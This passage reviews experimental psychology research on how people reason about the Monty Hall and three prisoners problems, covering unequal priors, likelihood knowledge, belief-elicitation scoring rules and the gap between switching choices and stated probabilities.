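When the doors start out equally likely, a subject who forgets the prior and one who uses it can both end up at 1/2. Burns (2017), in *Equiprobability principle or “no change” principle*, distinguished them by giving the doors unequal chances. Students at the University of Sydney read that, over many shows, the prize had been behind door A 30% of the time, door B 60% and door C 10%. They were asked to imagine that they had picked door A. The host then opened door C for some students and door B for the others. The analysis covered 266 students who had not seen a similar puzzle.

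If the host picks at random when he has a choice of doors, switching to door B wins with probability 0.8 and switching to door C with probability 0.4. Of the students who could switch to door B, 86% did, and of those who could switch to door C, 67% stayed. They had evidently taken in the chances they read, which supports the hybrid assumption for experiments that state the prior in numbers. But only four students gave the correct probability. Only 14% said 50%, and roughly a third kept the original ratio between the two remaining doors, as they would if they simply crossed out the opened door.

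Keeping the ratio puts door A at 1/3 if door C opens (0.3 out of 0.9) and at 3/4 if door B opens (0.3 out of 0.4). Both are above the stated prior of 0.3, so nobody can consistently hold both. But each student saw only one door open, and either answer alone would be correct if the host opened that door whenever he could.

When the doors have unequal chances of hiding the prize, the best plan is to pick the least likely one and then switch, because switching wins whenever the first pick was wrong. In 1999, Granberg had students play such a game repeatedly, with four doors whose chances were 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. According to Burns, only 7% of them switched in the first round, and in the last ten of 60 rounds they followed the best plan about 30% of the time.

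Herbranson and Wang had 12 students each play 100 rounds on a computer, with three options. Saenen and colleagues report the chances in the two conditions, which can be used to calculate the value of each plan.

| Chances of the three options | Chance of the option picked first | Wins by always staying | Wins by always switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.40 | 40% | 60% |
| 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.30 | 30% | 70% |
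| 0.20, 0.40, 0.40 | 0.40 | 40% | 60% |
| 0.20, 0.40, 0.40 | 0.20 | 20% | 80% |

The students failed to adopt the best plan in either condition. Their switch rate started fairly high and did not rise over the rounds. This could mean that they never knew which option was least likely, or that they knew but didn't see why anyone would pick it.

In the game with chances of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, a student who had to learn the chances from results would have found it hard. Over 100 rounds, the likeliest option holds the prize in only ten more rounds, on average, than either of the others, and there is about a one in eight chance that it does no better than a given one of them. In the other game the average gap is 20 rounds, so not knowing the chances is a weaker excuse there.

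Equal odds are also sometimes correct in that game. Suppose a student picks one of the 0.40 options and the computer, choosing at random when it can, eliminates the other 0.40 option. Prior times likelihood is 0.40 × 1/2 = 0.20 for the student's pick and 0.20 × 1 = 0.20 for the remaining option. A student who had learned the chances would therefore gain nothing by switching, while one who still thought the three options equally likely should switch.

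## Asking subjects for probabilities

An experimenter can ask subjects to state a probability instead of inferring their beliefs from their choices. A subject who says 1/3 before the host opens a door and 1/2 afterwards has reported both a prior and a posterior, so the experimenter doesn't have to assume the prior or guess how the subject breaks ties. After the host opens a door, subjects usually give the door they first chose a probability of 1/2, but they can reach that answer in several ways. They may count the remaining options, or treat the game as a new one with two options. They may not know how likely the host was to open each door, or they may know and not use it.

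### Different rules, same answer

Shimojo and Ichikawa (1989), in *Intuitive reasoning about probability*, explained the usual answers to the three prisoners problem by "subjective theorems", simple rules about probability that people follow without having learned them. Baratgin and Politzer (2010), in *Updating*, cite this study as one of several in which most people still answered 1/2 after reading exactly how the warden or host would choose, so people can go wrong without misunderstanding the warden.

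It is hard to tell from the original puzzle which rule someone is following, because different rules give the same answer. Ichikawa and Shimojo (2010), in *Development and implications of the studies concerning the "problem of three prisoners"*, recall that they changed the prior probabilities so that different rules gave different answers. For example, the answers differ if A and B each start with a 1/4 chance of a pardon, C starts with 1/2, and the warden says that B will be executed.

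| Rule | A's chance if all three start at 1/3 | A's chance if A, B and C start at 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Count the prisoners who are left | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Cross out B and keep the ratio between A and C | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Leave A's chance as it was | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Bayes' rule | 1/3 | 1/5 |

In the original puzzle, someone who thinks the warden's reply changes nothing still gets the right answer. With the new priors, each of the four rules gives a different answer, but the correct one is also harder to accept. Baratgin and Politzer credit Shimojo's 1989 work with the finding that people expect that the chances of the remaining options never fall when one option drops out. The correct answer, 1/5, is the only one in the last column below A's starting chance.

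In *Another Look at the Probabilities of the Notorious Three Prisoners*, Falk (1990) examined several intuitive rules for predicting whether A's chance will change and found that none holds in general. Falk instead proposed comparing the probability that the warden names B if A is to go free with the overall probability that he names B. In the original puzzle both are 1/2, so A's chance stays the same. With the new priors they are 1/2 and 5/8, so A's chance falls.

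### Counting the cases that are left

Fox and Levav (2004) propose in *Partition-Edit-Count* that people split the possibilities into cases that seem interchangeable, cross out the ones the evidence excludes, and count what is left. On this account, people start with three doors, cross out the open one, and give each of the remaining two a probability of 1/2.

Counting the remaining cases gives the right probability if the cases are detailed enough. Suppose three job applicants, A, B and C, are equally likely to be the best, and the employer learns that A is better than C. Someone who crosses out C and counts the two remaining applicants gives A a 1/2 chance of being the best. But there are six possible rankings, and the employer's information rules out the three in which C is above A. A comes first in two of the other three, so the correct answer is 2/3.

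An answer of 1/2 doesn't show that the subject forgot about the host. In the standard game, a player who picks door 1 faces four possible combinations of prize location and opened door: the prize behind door 1 with door 2 or door 3 open, behind door 2 with door 3 open, and behind door 3 with door 2 open. If the host opens door 3, two combinations remain, with the prize behind door 1 or door 2. A player who treats them as equally likely gives door 1 a probability of 1/2. To get 1/3, the player has to notice that the prize is twice as likely to be behind door 2.

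Fox and Levav's participants gave different answers to conditional probability problems when the researchers added irrelevant information, changed the wording slightly or grouped the events differently. These changes should not affect someone who applies Bayes' rule, but they could affect how a person divides up the cases. Participants' descriptions of their own reasoning also supported the idea that they were dividing up cases. *Reasoning in the Monty Hall problem* varied the number of doors and prizes and also found that subjects partitioned the probability.

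When the doors had unequal prior probabilities, more of Burns's students kept the ratio between the remaining doors than answered 50%, so counting doors cannot fully explain their answers. Fox and Levav's account can explain this result if people count shares of the probability instead of doors, but it then predicts the same answer as the rule of eliminating the opened door and keeping the ratio between the others.

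### Treating the game as a new one

Baratgin and Politzer suggest why people leave the opened door out of their calculation. They distinguish two situations in which people revise a probability. In focusing, the world stays the same and the person learns something about it. In updating, the world changes. A basket holds two bananas, two apples and a pear. If someone takes one fruit at random and says it is not a banana, the listener focuses on the other three. If someone removes the bananas, the listener updates to a basket of three. The chance of the pear is 1/3 either way, so people can mix up the two situations without noticing.

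Baratgin and Politzer argue that players get the Monty Hall game wrong because they see the host's action as turning a game with three doors into a game with two, and then answer correctly for the new game. They tested this with three tubes, one of which held a cotton ball. Participants chose a tube and wrote down the answer to "What is the probability that the ball is in the tube initially chosen?" After explaining how he would choose which tube to open, the experimenter, who knew where the ball was, opened an empty tube from the other two and asked the question again.

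In the first experiment, 22 of 23 students in the standard version changed their probability estimate from 1/3 to 1/2. A typical explanation was that there were now only two tubes, so the chances were equal. In debriefing, the students showed they had understood how the experimenter chose the tube but had not used this knowledge.

Another 24 students heard an extra message before any tube opened, that "at least one tube" of the two was empty. They already knew this, since only one of the three tubes held the ball, yet 11 of them changed their answer from 1/3 to 1/2. The likelihoods can't explain this change, because the message was certain to be true wherever the ball was. Baratgin and Politzer attribute it to people assuming that whatever an experimenter tells them is relevant.

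In the second experiment, 100 students also played a version in which the experimenter chose at random which of the two empty tubes to open, even if one was the student's own. The tube he opened turned out to be one of the other two. Here 1/2 is correct, because he was equally likely to open that tube whether the ball was in the student's tube or in the remaining one. All 100 students answered 1/2, and 98 also answered 1/2 in the standard version. Seventy-six said the two games were the same. Thirteen noticed that the experimenter had chosen from a different set of tubes, but only five of them said the answers should differ.

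The third experiment made the chances visible. A ball fell through one of three tubes, and the middle tube split at the bottom like an upside-down Y. The left tube and left branch led to one box, and the right tube and right branch led to another. A confederate of the experimenter always chose the middle tube. In one condition, the experimenter lifted a screen to show that one box was empty. If the right-hand box was empty, the ball was twice as likely to have come through the left tube as through the middle one, because half of the balls dropped into the middle tube would have gone right. In another condition, he removed one of the straight tubes instead. The fourth experiment repeated this, but the chosen tube had a 1/4 chance of holding the ball and one of the other tubes had a 1/2 chance. The table shows the percentage of participants who gave each answer. Some gave other answers.

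| Experiment | Answer for the chosen tube | Standard version | Experimenter reveals an empty box | Experimenter removes a tube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chances (24 people) | 1/2 | 96% | 8% | 100% |
| Equal chances (24 people) | 1/3 (Bayes' rule) | 4% | 79% | 0% |
| Unequal chances (12 people) | 1/3 (keeps the ratio) | 92% | 0% | 83% |
| Unequal chances (12 people) | 1/5 (Bayes' rule) | 8% | 67% | 0% |

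These participants were university staff, researchers and doctoral students, but 84% of 19 second-year computer science students also gave 1/3 when they saw the empty box. Someone who only counted the two routes into the remaining box would have said 1/2. In the unequal version, only one person said 1/4, so most people were not leaving their first answer unchanged. People can weigh likelihoods when they can see a ball that may roll either way. The unequal version had only 12 participants, though, so its result needs repeating.

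The experiments are less convincing on whether the usual answer is reasonable. Baratgin and Politzer treat 1/2 as coherent for someone who believes that the game has changed. The participants may well have reasoned that way, but they had no good reason to believe it. The ball had already fallen when the experimenter took a tube away, and he had promised to remove one it had not fallen through. His choice gives the same information as the host's, so the correct answer in that condition is 1/3, if he picks at random when he could remove either tube. An answer of 1/2 would be right if he then dropped the ball again through one of the two remaining tubes, which he did not do.

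The third condition also doesn't distinguish the updating account from counting, because both lead to 1/2 in that condition and in the standard version. The Y-shaped tube makes it clear that nothing has changed and shows how likely the ball is to reach each box, and either could have produced the improvement.

### Knowing the likelihoods and not using them

Wilcox asked subjects for the likelihoods as well as the posterior. He recruited people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and kept only those who said they had not heard of the puzzle. He asked them to imagine that door A, their own pick, hid the prize, and to state the probability that the host would open door C. He then asked for the same probability if door B hid the prize. The correct answers are 50% and 100%. Finally, he asked how likely each of the two closed doors was to hide the prize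 after the host had revealed a goat.

Of the 50 people who had received no training, 42 gave both likelihoods correctly, but 40 of those 42 did not think door B was more probable. None of the 50 gave the correct posteriors, even though they had answered the questions about the host just before. The untrained group rated their confidence at 3.16 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 2.56 for a second group that had been taught the correct reasoning.

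Wilcox's experiment shows that knowing the likelihoods is not enough to get the puzzle right. Wilcox concludes that it falsifies the view that people go wrong because they don't know the likelihoods. But the experiment overstates how many people know them, because Wilcox excluded everyone who failed a short set of comprehension questions. One question asked which door the host would open if the player had picked A and the prize was behind B. Anyone who answers "door C" already knows that the likelihood of the host opening it in that case is 100%. Of the 196 people who finished the survey, only 102 passed these checks and said that the puzzle was new to them.

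Terao (2024), in *Why the Problem of Three Prisoners Is Difficult*, studied 68 students on an introductory statistics course. Over two weeks they learned basic probability and Bayes' theorem and then worked on the prisoners problem. Even students who could solve basic Bayesian exercises found it hard, and they had particular trouble extracting the likelihoods from the text. Those who understood the likelihoods and represented the problem correctly were likely to solve it. This result is compatible with Wilcox's, because Terao's students knew the formula but struggled to find the numbers to put in it, whereas most of Wilcox's participants had the numbers and did not realize that they mattered.

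An earlier experiment supports Wilcox's point without screening people on their understanding. In Aaron and Spivey's *Frequency vs. Probability Formats* (1998), Cornell students saw a diagram of the game and heard a description that specified how the host chooses. They then answered questions about either frequencies or probabilities. The frequency group imagined 30,000 rounds in which the player picks door A. They said in how many rounds the car is behind each door, in how many the host opens door B, and in how many of those the car is behind each door. The probability group answered the same questions about a single round. A second experiment added questions so that students had to work out every component of Bayes' theorem, and a third supplied the answers to the first six questions, including the likelihoods.

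| Experiment | Correct posteriors, frequency version | Correct posteriors, probability version | Chose to switch, frequency version | Chose to switch, probability version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: fewer questions (112 students) | 7% | 0% | 21% | 18% |
| 2: all components (68 students) | 21% | 0% | 29% | 12% |
| 3: first six answers supplied (75 students) | 26% | 0% | 37% | 27% |

None of the 125 students given the probability version got the posteriors right, including the 37 whose materials stated the likelihoods. Ignorance of the host's rule does not easily explain this result.

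Aaron and Spivey conclude that people reason better with natural frequencies, which are counts of events such as 5,000 rounds out of 15,000, but their frequency questions also required less arithmetic. The host opens door B in 5,000 of the rounds with the car behind A, in none of those with the car behind B, and in all 10,000 of those with the car behind C. These counts are also the correct answers to the final questions, so a student who had them could copy them. In the probability version, the same step means turning 1/2, 0 and 1 into 1/3, 0 and 2/3. Aaron and Spivey considered copying in the third experiment, where they had supplied the counts, and thought it unlikely because the effect was about as large in the second. But in the second experiment too, students who had worked out the counts needed no further calculation. The frequency version helps people reach the right numbers, but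 this doesn't show that they would know how to combine a prior and a likelihood given as probabilities.

### A correct answer from a faulty argument

If 1/2 can come from several kinds of reasoning, so can 2/3. Fallis and Lewis collected arguments for the correct answer from textbooks, videos and popular books, and found three that are common and invalid:

- The host could not have opened the player's door, so his opening another one says nothing about it. It stays at 1/3, and the other closed door gets 2/3.
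- The player knew in advance that the host would reveal a losing door, so the player's door stays at 1/3 (the textbook argument mentioned earlier).
- Switching wins whenever the first pick was wrong, which happens two times in three.

Each argument leads to 2/3 in the standard game. To show that the arguments are invalid, Fallis and Lewis apply them to games that meet the same assumptions but have a different answer. The table gives the chance that each argument assigns to winning by switching from door 1 to door 2 after door 3 opens.

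| Argument | Host opens an unpicked door blindly and reveals a loser | Host opens door 3 whenever he can | Doors start at 1/3, 2/15 and 8/15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| He could not open the player's door | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| The player knew he would reveal a loser | Does not apply | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Switching wins if the first pick was wrong | Does not apply | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Correct answer | 1/2 | 1/2 | 4/9 |

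Fallis and Lewis also give an everyday example. Your keys are in your pockets, in your backpack or in the car, and you're too tired to walk to the car. If you search your pockets and find nothing, the chance that the keys are in the car goes up, even though you could not have searched there. The first argument implies that this chance would stay the same.

The third argument is sound for a player who must choose a policy before any door opens. To apply it after door 3 opens, the player must also see that the two unpicked doors were interchangeable beforehand, so switching is equally good whichever one opens. Fallis and Lewis say that, to their knowledge, nobody else includes this step.

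Fallis and Lewis reject the defence that these are shortened versions of valid arguments and that readers can fill in the rest. They reply that the missing part is usually most of the proof, and that an audience without much mathematics has almost certainly not worked it out. Wilcox's second experiment supports them. In its version of the game, the host opens door C only 10% of the time when the prize is behind door A, the player's choice. When door C opens, door B therefore has a probability of 10/11, or about 91%. Before seeing this game, some participants read one of two popular explanations of the standard game, either a list of the possible arrangements or the argument that the 2/3 passes to the remaining door. Of the 25 people who read the list, 17 wrongly chose 66% for door B, which is the answer for the standard game. So did 18 of the 25 who read the argument, but only one of the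 25 who read no explanation.

A high success rate therefore doesn't necessarily show that subjects used likelihoods. Bruckmaier, Krauss and colleagues (2021), in *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions*, gave 2,643 students in Luxembourg a version with drawings of the three possible arrangements of car and goats, and asked in how many of them switching would win the car. Of these students, 67% solved it. But counting arrangements is the third argument in Fallis and Lewis's list, so a student could solve the problem without considering how likely the host was to open the door he did. To find out whether subjects use likelihoods, an experimenter has to ask them about a host for whom the shortcuts fail.

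### Rounding, question format and asking twice

Wilcox accepted 33% or 34% as 1/3, but not 32%. In the group that had taken the lesson, 16 of 50 gave correct posteriors by this standard. Another three answered 30% and 70%, and two gave 66% and 33% the wrong way round, perhaps because they mixed up the boxes on the form. Counting all five would raise the rate from 32% to 42%. Rounding can't turn 1/3 into 1/2, so it doesn't undermine the main finding. It would matter more with a biased host, where a subject who correctly arrives at 3/7, or about 43%, would say 40% if they rounded to the nearest ten.

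The probabilities that subjects state also may not add up to 100%. In the game with the biased host, Wilcox offered a menu of percentages for each door. Among the 25 people who had read no explanation, 21 chose 50% for door B but only 19 chose 50% for door A, so at least two people gave probabilities that didn't add up to 100%. The menus included the correct answers, 91% and 9%, but only one person chose each.

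Asking the same question before and after the host acts may suggest to subjects that their answer should change. Baratgin and Politzer compare this to a well-known experiment by McGarrigle and Donaldson in which children changed a correct answer about number after an adult intervened and asked again, apparently for this reason. The 11 students who moved to 1/2 after a message they already knew to be true may have done the same. Asking twice also shows what subjects believed at the start. All 171 participants in the first three tube experiments initially gave 1/3, which is good evidence that people hold the intended prior for a single option, even if many go wrong about two options together. An experimenter could keep this benefit and test whether repetition affects the answers by asking half of the subjects both questions and the other half only the second, then comparing the final answers.

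### Paying for truthful answers

Aaron and Spivey gave no reward for taking part. Wilcox paid $9 for finishing and a $6 bonus for correct answers to certain questions, because pilot runs had shown that bonuses improved the answers. He didn't tell subjects which questions counted. He awarded the bonus for correct likelihoods so that people in both groups could earn it. A bonus for correct answers encourages effort, but it doesn't reward people for saying what they believe. For example, a subject who remembers that the official answer is 2/3 but thinks it is wrong would still have to write 2/3 to earn such a bonus.

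Economists have designed payment rules that reward truthful reports whatever the belief. In the binarized scoring rule, the subject states a probability q for an event and gets a chance of winning a fixed prize. The chance is 1 − (1 − q)² if the event happens and 1 − q² if it doesn't. For a subject whose real belief is p, the overall chance of winning is

p × [1 − (1 − q)²] + (1 − p) × [1 − q²] = 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²

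Only the last term depends on the report, and it is smallest when q equals p. Anyone who wants the prize therefore does best by reporting truthfully, regardless of their attitude to risk.

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2020), in *Belief Elicitation*, tested the rule on 299 students in Pittsburgh. They told the students the chance that the computer had selected a red urn instead of a blue one, for example 3 in 10, and asked them to report it back. The students did not have to revise any beliefs, so any other answer was false. In the group that saw the chances of winning for each possible report, 41.5% of answers were false, and only 15% of participants told the truth every time. In a second group, which knew only that an $8 prize was at stake and that truthful reporting gave the best chance of winning it, 20.6% of answers were false. A third group saw their chances of winning only at the end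 of each round, and their share of false answers rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.1% in the last two.

The false answers tended towards 1/2. A subject who reports 1/2 has a 75% chance of winning whether or not the event happens, while one who truthfully reports 0.8 has a 96% chance if it happens and only a 36% chance if it doesn't. Danz and colleagues think that some people prefer the option that looks safer, and that they lose little by choosing it. By the formula above, a subject who believes the first door has a probability of 1/3 but reports 1/2 lowers the chance of winning by 1/36, or 2.8 percentage points. With an $8 prize, the expected loss is about 22 cents.

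This is a particular problem for the Monty Hall game, because the rule pulls reports towards 1/2, the most common wrong answer. A subject who had correctly revised to 1/3 could be recorded as believing the odds were equal. The effect is probably too small to explain the usual results. When the students in Danz and colleagues' experiment saw the figures, they reported exactly 1/2 for 8.6% of the chances that were not 1/2, and for 9.3% of the probabilities they had to revise after drawing balls from the urn. In the other versions, the shares were 3.2% and 4.3%. Subjects in the tube and door studies reported 1/2 in 80% or more of standard games, and those studies did not use this rule.

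Danz and colleagues suggest asking less precise questions, because a question about whether a belief is above or below some value can carry a larger penalty for a false answer. In the Monty Hall game, that value should be between 1/3 and 1/2. The earlier bet with the larger prize for staying has a cutoff of 2/5, which is in this range.

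## When choices and stated probabilities disagree

When experimenters ask the same subjects for both a decision and a probability in the Monty Hall game, the two answers often don't match. People who have practised the game, or who face many more than three doors, switch more often than beginners do, but most of them still say that each remaining door has a 1/2 chance of hiding the prize. Psychologists call this a dissociation between choice and judgment.

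A single subject who switches but puts the chance of winning by switching at 1/2 may only be breaking a tie. The puzzle is that groups become more willing to switch while their stated probabilities hardly change. Only experiments that record both choices and probabilities can detect this. Of the 26 articles in the 2018 review by Saenen and colleagues, 12 recorded both, 13 recorded only choices and one recorded only probabilities.

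### Practice changes choices more than reports

In *Reasoning in the Monty Hall problem*, Franco-Watkins, Derks and Dougherty (2003) trained students with 30 rounds of a card game, using either three cards or ten. In the ten-card game the dealer turned over eight losing cards, so switching won nine times in ten. The students then answered one Monty Hall problem with three or ten doors and stated the probabilities. Playing the card game made them more willing to switch, but hardly anyone gave the right probabilities. Their learning was also narrow, since after ten-card training more students switched when the final problem had ten doors than when it had three.

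Saenen, Van Dooren and Onghena had 68 students play a longer game of 80 rounds with cards and showed them an updated summary of their results after every round. Switching rose most among students who saw separate counts of wins for staying and for switching. Few students in any group gave correct probabilities. According to Tubau and colleagues, the researchers checked the students' probabilities at several points in the game and found no improvement.

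*An electrophysiological examination of neural activity during anticipation of feedback stimulus* (Hirao, 2018), a doctoral thesis at Waseda University, describes a game of 360 rounds. A table on the screen showed each student's wins and losses so far, separately for staying and for switching. The 21 students Hirao analysed switched in 53.9% of the first 180 rounds and 65.5% of the last 180. They stated their chances of winning by staying and by switching before, halfway through and after the game. They also said which choice was better, with "both the same" as a possible answer.

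| When Hirao asked | Said switching was better | Gave 50% for both choices |
|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 0 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
| After 180 rounds | 10 of 21 | 18 of 21 |
| After 360 rounds | 14 of 21 | 16 of 21 |

At the end, nobody gave the correct probabilities of 1/3 for staying and 2/3 for switching. Four students gave 33% for staying and 50% for switching, which don't add up to 100%. Of the 21 students, 14 said switching was better, but only five did not give 50% for both choices. At least nine must therefore have said that switching was better and also that the two choices were equally likely to win. Their stated probabilities conflicted with their own statement that switching was better, as well as with their choices.

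The sample is not quite typical because Hirao left out seven other students whose choices were too one-sided. He was recording brain activity and needed enough rounds of each kind from every student. Some of those left out may have switched almost every time and may have understood more than the students he kept. The published article on the experiment, *Brain activities associated with learning of the Monty Hall Dilemma task* (2017), likewise reports that repetition made students switch more without any obvious gain in understanding.

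### More boxes, and no first pick

The gap appears even without practice. In *The Collapsing Choice Theory*, Stibel, Dror and Ben-Zeev (2008) described an imaginary game to people who answered only once. One box held $20 and each of the others held $1. In one version there were 100 boxes, and the host opened 98 of the 99 the player had not picked. After deciding whether to switch, subjects stated the probability that the $20 was in their final box.

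In another experiment, subjects made no first pick. One box stood alone on a table, and the other two, or 99, stood on a second table. The host opened all but one of the boxes on the second table, and the subject chose between the two still closed. Choosing the box on the second table was equivalent to switching. In a third experiment, run online, the researchers asked some people to memorise seven shapes before answering.

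| Version | Switched | Switchers who said 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 boxes | 1 of 16 | The one switcher gave no estimate |
| 100 boxes | 8 of 16 | 4 of the 6 who gave an estimate |
| 3 boxes, online | 5 of 36 | 60% |
| 3 boxes, online, with shapes to remember | 23 of 46 | 75% |
| 3 boxes, no first pick | 16 of 32 | 9 of the 12 who gave an estimate |
| 100 boxes, no first pick | 22 of 29 | 15 of the 19 who gave an estimate |

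Changing the game moved the switch rate from 6% to as much as 76%, but people still usually reported a probability of 0.50. Most people who stayed also gave 0.50, including 12 of the 15 in the three-box version of the first experiment and six of the eight in the 100-box version. When there was no first pick, only two of the 12 switchers in the three-box version and two of the 19 in the 100-box version stated the correct probability. Some of these groups are small, but reports of 0.50 appear in all of them.

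### Where the reports did change

*The Equiprobability Bias in the Monty Hall Dilemma* (Saenen, Heyvaert and colleagues, 2014) reports an exception to the common pattern. In the experiment, 289 students played ten rounds with 3, 10 or 50 cups, one of which hid a toy. The students were in primary school (average age 10), secondary school (15) or university (19). They played in groups of five and took turns making the first pick, so each student made it in only two rounds. After every round the experimenter announced what staying and switching would have won.

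| Cups | Students | Switches in 10 rounds | Said switching was best | Correct chance for staying | Correct chance for switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Primary | 4.5 | 18% | 8% | 0% |
| 3 | Secondary | 4.1 | 31% | 27% | 3% |
| 3 | University | 3.5 | 29% | 19% | 10% |
| 10 | Primary | 5.8 | 38% | 28% | 13% |
| 10 | Secondary | 6.6 | 79% | 63% | 22% |
| 10 | University | 7.7 | 97% | 75% | 29% |
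| 50 | Primary | 8.8 | 91% | 31% | 20% |
| 50 | Secondary | 9.1 | 100% | 77% | 50% |
| 50 | University | 9.1 | 93% | 82% | 25% |

With 50 cups, 82% of the university students correctly put the chance of winning by staying at 2%, so at most 18% could have said 1/2. Most of the 100-box subjects who answered Stibel's question only once said 1/2. However, the students saw ten results, and with 50 cups switching has about an 82% chance of winning all ten rounds.

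It is more puzzling that only a quarter of the same university students gave the correct 98% for switching. The chances of winning by staying and by switching must add up to 100%, so anyone who knew one should have been able to work out the other. Saenen and colleagues call the result new and leave it unexplained. Many students may have left the first cup at its original 1 in 50 and never worked out where the remaining probability had gone. Burns calls this way of thinking the "no change" principle. It gives the right answer for staying in the standard game however many cups there are, so a correct answer about staying is weak evidence of understanding on its own.

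The strict scoring also exaggerates the gap. Saenen and colleagues counted only 98% as the correct chance of winning by switching with 50 cups, and only 66.7% with three. They marked students who answered 95% or 60% wrong, just like those who answered 50%, although 95% and 60% both fit a decision to switch. Counting the subjects who put switching above 1/2 would be a fairer comparison with their choices. Hirao's and Stibel's data are more useful here because they show how many subjects said exactly 1/2.

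### Do choices follow the strength of the evidence?

Stibel and colleagues explain their results with the collapsing choice theory. With three boxes, people can think about each box separately. With many more, they cannot keep all the boxes in mind, so they group together the ones they did not pick. When the host opens all but one of that group, people give the last box the weight of the whole group, and it feels like the stronger candidate. On this account, people choose based on how strong the evidence feels, but when asked for a probability, they count the two closed boxes and say 1/2.

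If the lumping begins when memory is full, switching should jump at around seven or eight boxes, since people can typically hold about seven items in mind. Stibel and colleagues tested this on 152 students with between five and ten boxes. Switching rose with the number of boxes, and significantly more students switched with eight boxes than with five, six and seven combined. But the difference between seven and eight boxes was not significant (p = 0.10). Students with five or six boxes switched significantly less than those with more, and students with nine or ten switched significantly more than those with fewer. A steady rise with no jump would produce all of these differences.

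In their review, Saenen and colleagues reject the working-memory explanation. They doubt that a game with 100 doors takes more working memory than a game with three, and think that more doors simply make it obvious that the first pick was probably wrong. This account is simpler, but it doesn't explain why people who see that their first pick was probably wrong still give it a chance of 1/2 after the host opens the other doors.

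Another of Franco-Watkins's experiments is hard to reconcile with the more general idea that people's choices follow evidence their reported probabilities don't reflect. Students watched an imaginary player's rigged results before making their own decision. According to Tubau and colleagues, all the students who saw staying win 90% of the time stayed, but fewer than half of those who saw switching win 90% of the time switched. Since the evidence was equally strong in both cases, choices must also depend on an attachment to the first pick. The cup experiment challenges the claim about reported probabilities, since those the older students gave for staying changed greatly as the number of cups grew.

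### Do players learn a habit without a belief?

Another account is that people learn to switch through practice, as animals learn to press the better of two levers. Each win after switching makes the next switch a little more likely, without the player forming a view about why switching wins. This would explain why Hirao's students changed gradually. It would also explain why experience with ten cards carried over less well to three doors than to ten, since a belief about what the host's action reveals should apply to any number of doors.

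The account cannot explain Stibel's results, because those subjects answered once and could not have formed a habit. It also fits only part of Hirao's results, because two-thirds of his students ended up saying that switching was better, so they had noticed the advantage and could state it. Tubau and colleagues say that people who notice the advantage switch more often than people who don't, though they can rarely explain it. In one study they describe, only one of 17 people seemed able to state the best strategy after about 250 rounds, and that person described the steps without giving a reason for them.

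Hirao's students may instead have treated "which is better?" and "what is the probability?" as different questions. They may have answered the first from the table on the screen, and the second by looking at two closed cards and reasoning as they had before the game. Someone who believed that the program was rigged in favour of switching, as some of Tubau's subjects did, could hold both views without sensing a conflict, by taking 1/2 as the probability in a fair game and attributing switching's extra wins to the rigging. An experimenter could test this by asking subjects to predict, for example, how many of the next 30 rounds switching would win. A subject who answers 20 and also gives switching a probability of 1/2 has learned how often switching wins but has not used that frequency to judge the probability for each door.

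### Do subjects only break the tie differently?

The simplest explanation is that people's beliefs stay the same, but they change how they choose between doors they think are equally likely to win. Tubau and colleagues argue for a version of this view, in which practice and high rewards can overcome the emotional pull of the first choice, but people keep believing the odds are equal until someone explains how to divide up the possibilities.

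If that pull disappeared, people who believe the odds are equal should switch about half the time. In three of Stibel's groups, half of the subjects did switch (47 of 94 in total). One group had 100 boxes, one had shapes to remember, and one played the three-box game with the first pick removed. Most of those who switched and gave an estimate said 0.50. These results can be explained without any change of belief.

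Rates well above one half are harder to explain. In the 100-box game with no first pick, 22 of 29 students took the box from the crowded table, and 15 of them said it had a 1/2 chance. If all seven who took the lone box also thought the odds were equal, then 22 students held that belief, and 15 of them chose the crowded table. Coin tosses would produce a majority that large for that table only about one time in 15. If fewer of the seven thought the odds were equal, the split would be more lopsided. This is suggestive, but the sample is too small to settle the matter.

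Hirao's experiment gives stronger evidence. The first-half rate of 53.9% (standard error 2.8 points) is close to what indifferent players would produce, but the second-half rate of 65.5% is about four standard errors above one half. Tie-breaking alone also does not readily explain why at least nine students said switching was better, since an indifferent person would have chosen "both the same".

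In an earlier experiment by Hirao, 32 students played the standard game and two others in which staying and switching won equally often. They switched in 45.2% of rounds in the standard game, and in 37.7% and 36.2% of rounds in the other two. Noticing the advantage of switching might therefore explain only about eight percentage points of the switching in the standard game. Again, none of the students gave the correct probabilities for that game.

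If nearly everyone who said 1/2 switched, that would be the hardest result to explain by tie-breaking, because a real tie should leave some people on each side. This pattern is rarer than summaries of the research suggest. Students switched in about nine rounds out of ten with 50 cups, but most of the older ones no longer thought staying had a 1/2 chance, so they had no tie to break. The primary school pupils came closer to the pattern. Of these, 91% said switching was best and only 31% gave the correct chance for staying, so more than half must have recommended switching while giving the wrong chance for staying. But those wrong answers need not have been 1/2, and ten-year-olds may know which cup to take long before they can express the reason as a percentage.

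A slightly larger prize for staying would help show whether subjects were indifferent between staying and switching or preferred one, but Stibel's, Saenen's and Hirao's subjects could win the same prize either way.

### The conflict over memory load

In Stibel's online experiment, asking subjects to remember shapes raised switching from 14% to 50%, but in De Neys and Verschueren's experiment, a second task lowered switching. Saenen and colleagues discount Stibel's result, partly on the grounds that subjects did not do the memory task while solving the puzzle.

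That objection is weaker than it sounds, because Stibel's subjects were supposed to be holding the shapes in mind as they decided. They memorised the shapes after reading the puzzle, made their choice and stated a probability, and only then recalled the shapes. A better objection is that Stibel and colleagues do not report how well people recalled the shapes, so we cannot tell how hard they tried.

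Both results could be correct if memory load has two effects. It may stop the few people who would have worked out the answer from doing so, which lowers switching. It may also distract everybody else from thoughts that favour the first pick, such as how bad it would feel to give up the winning box. The second effect would show mainly in Stibel's study, which had no "equal" answer for indifferent people to give. Three-quarters of the subjects who switched under load gave a probability of 0.50, which supports this reading, since load may have made them less attached to their first box but did not improve their probability judgements.

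### What the 2018 review concluded, and what explanation can do

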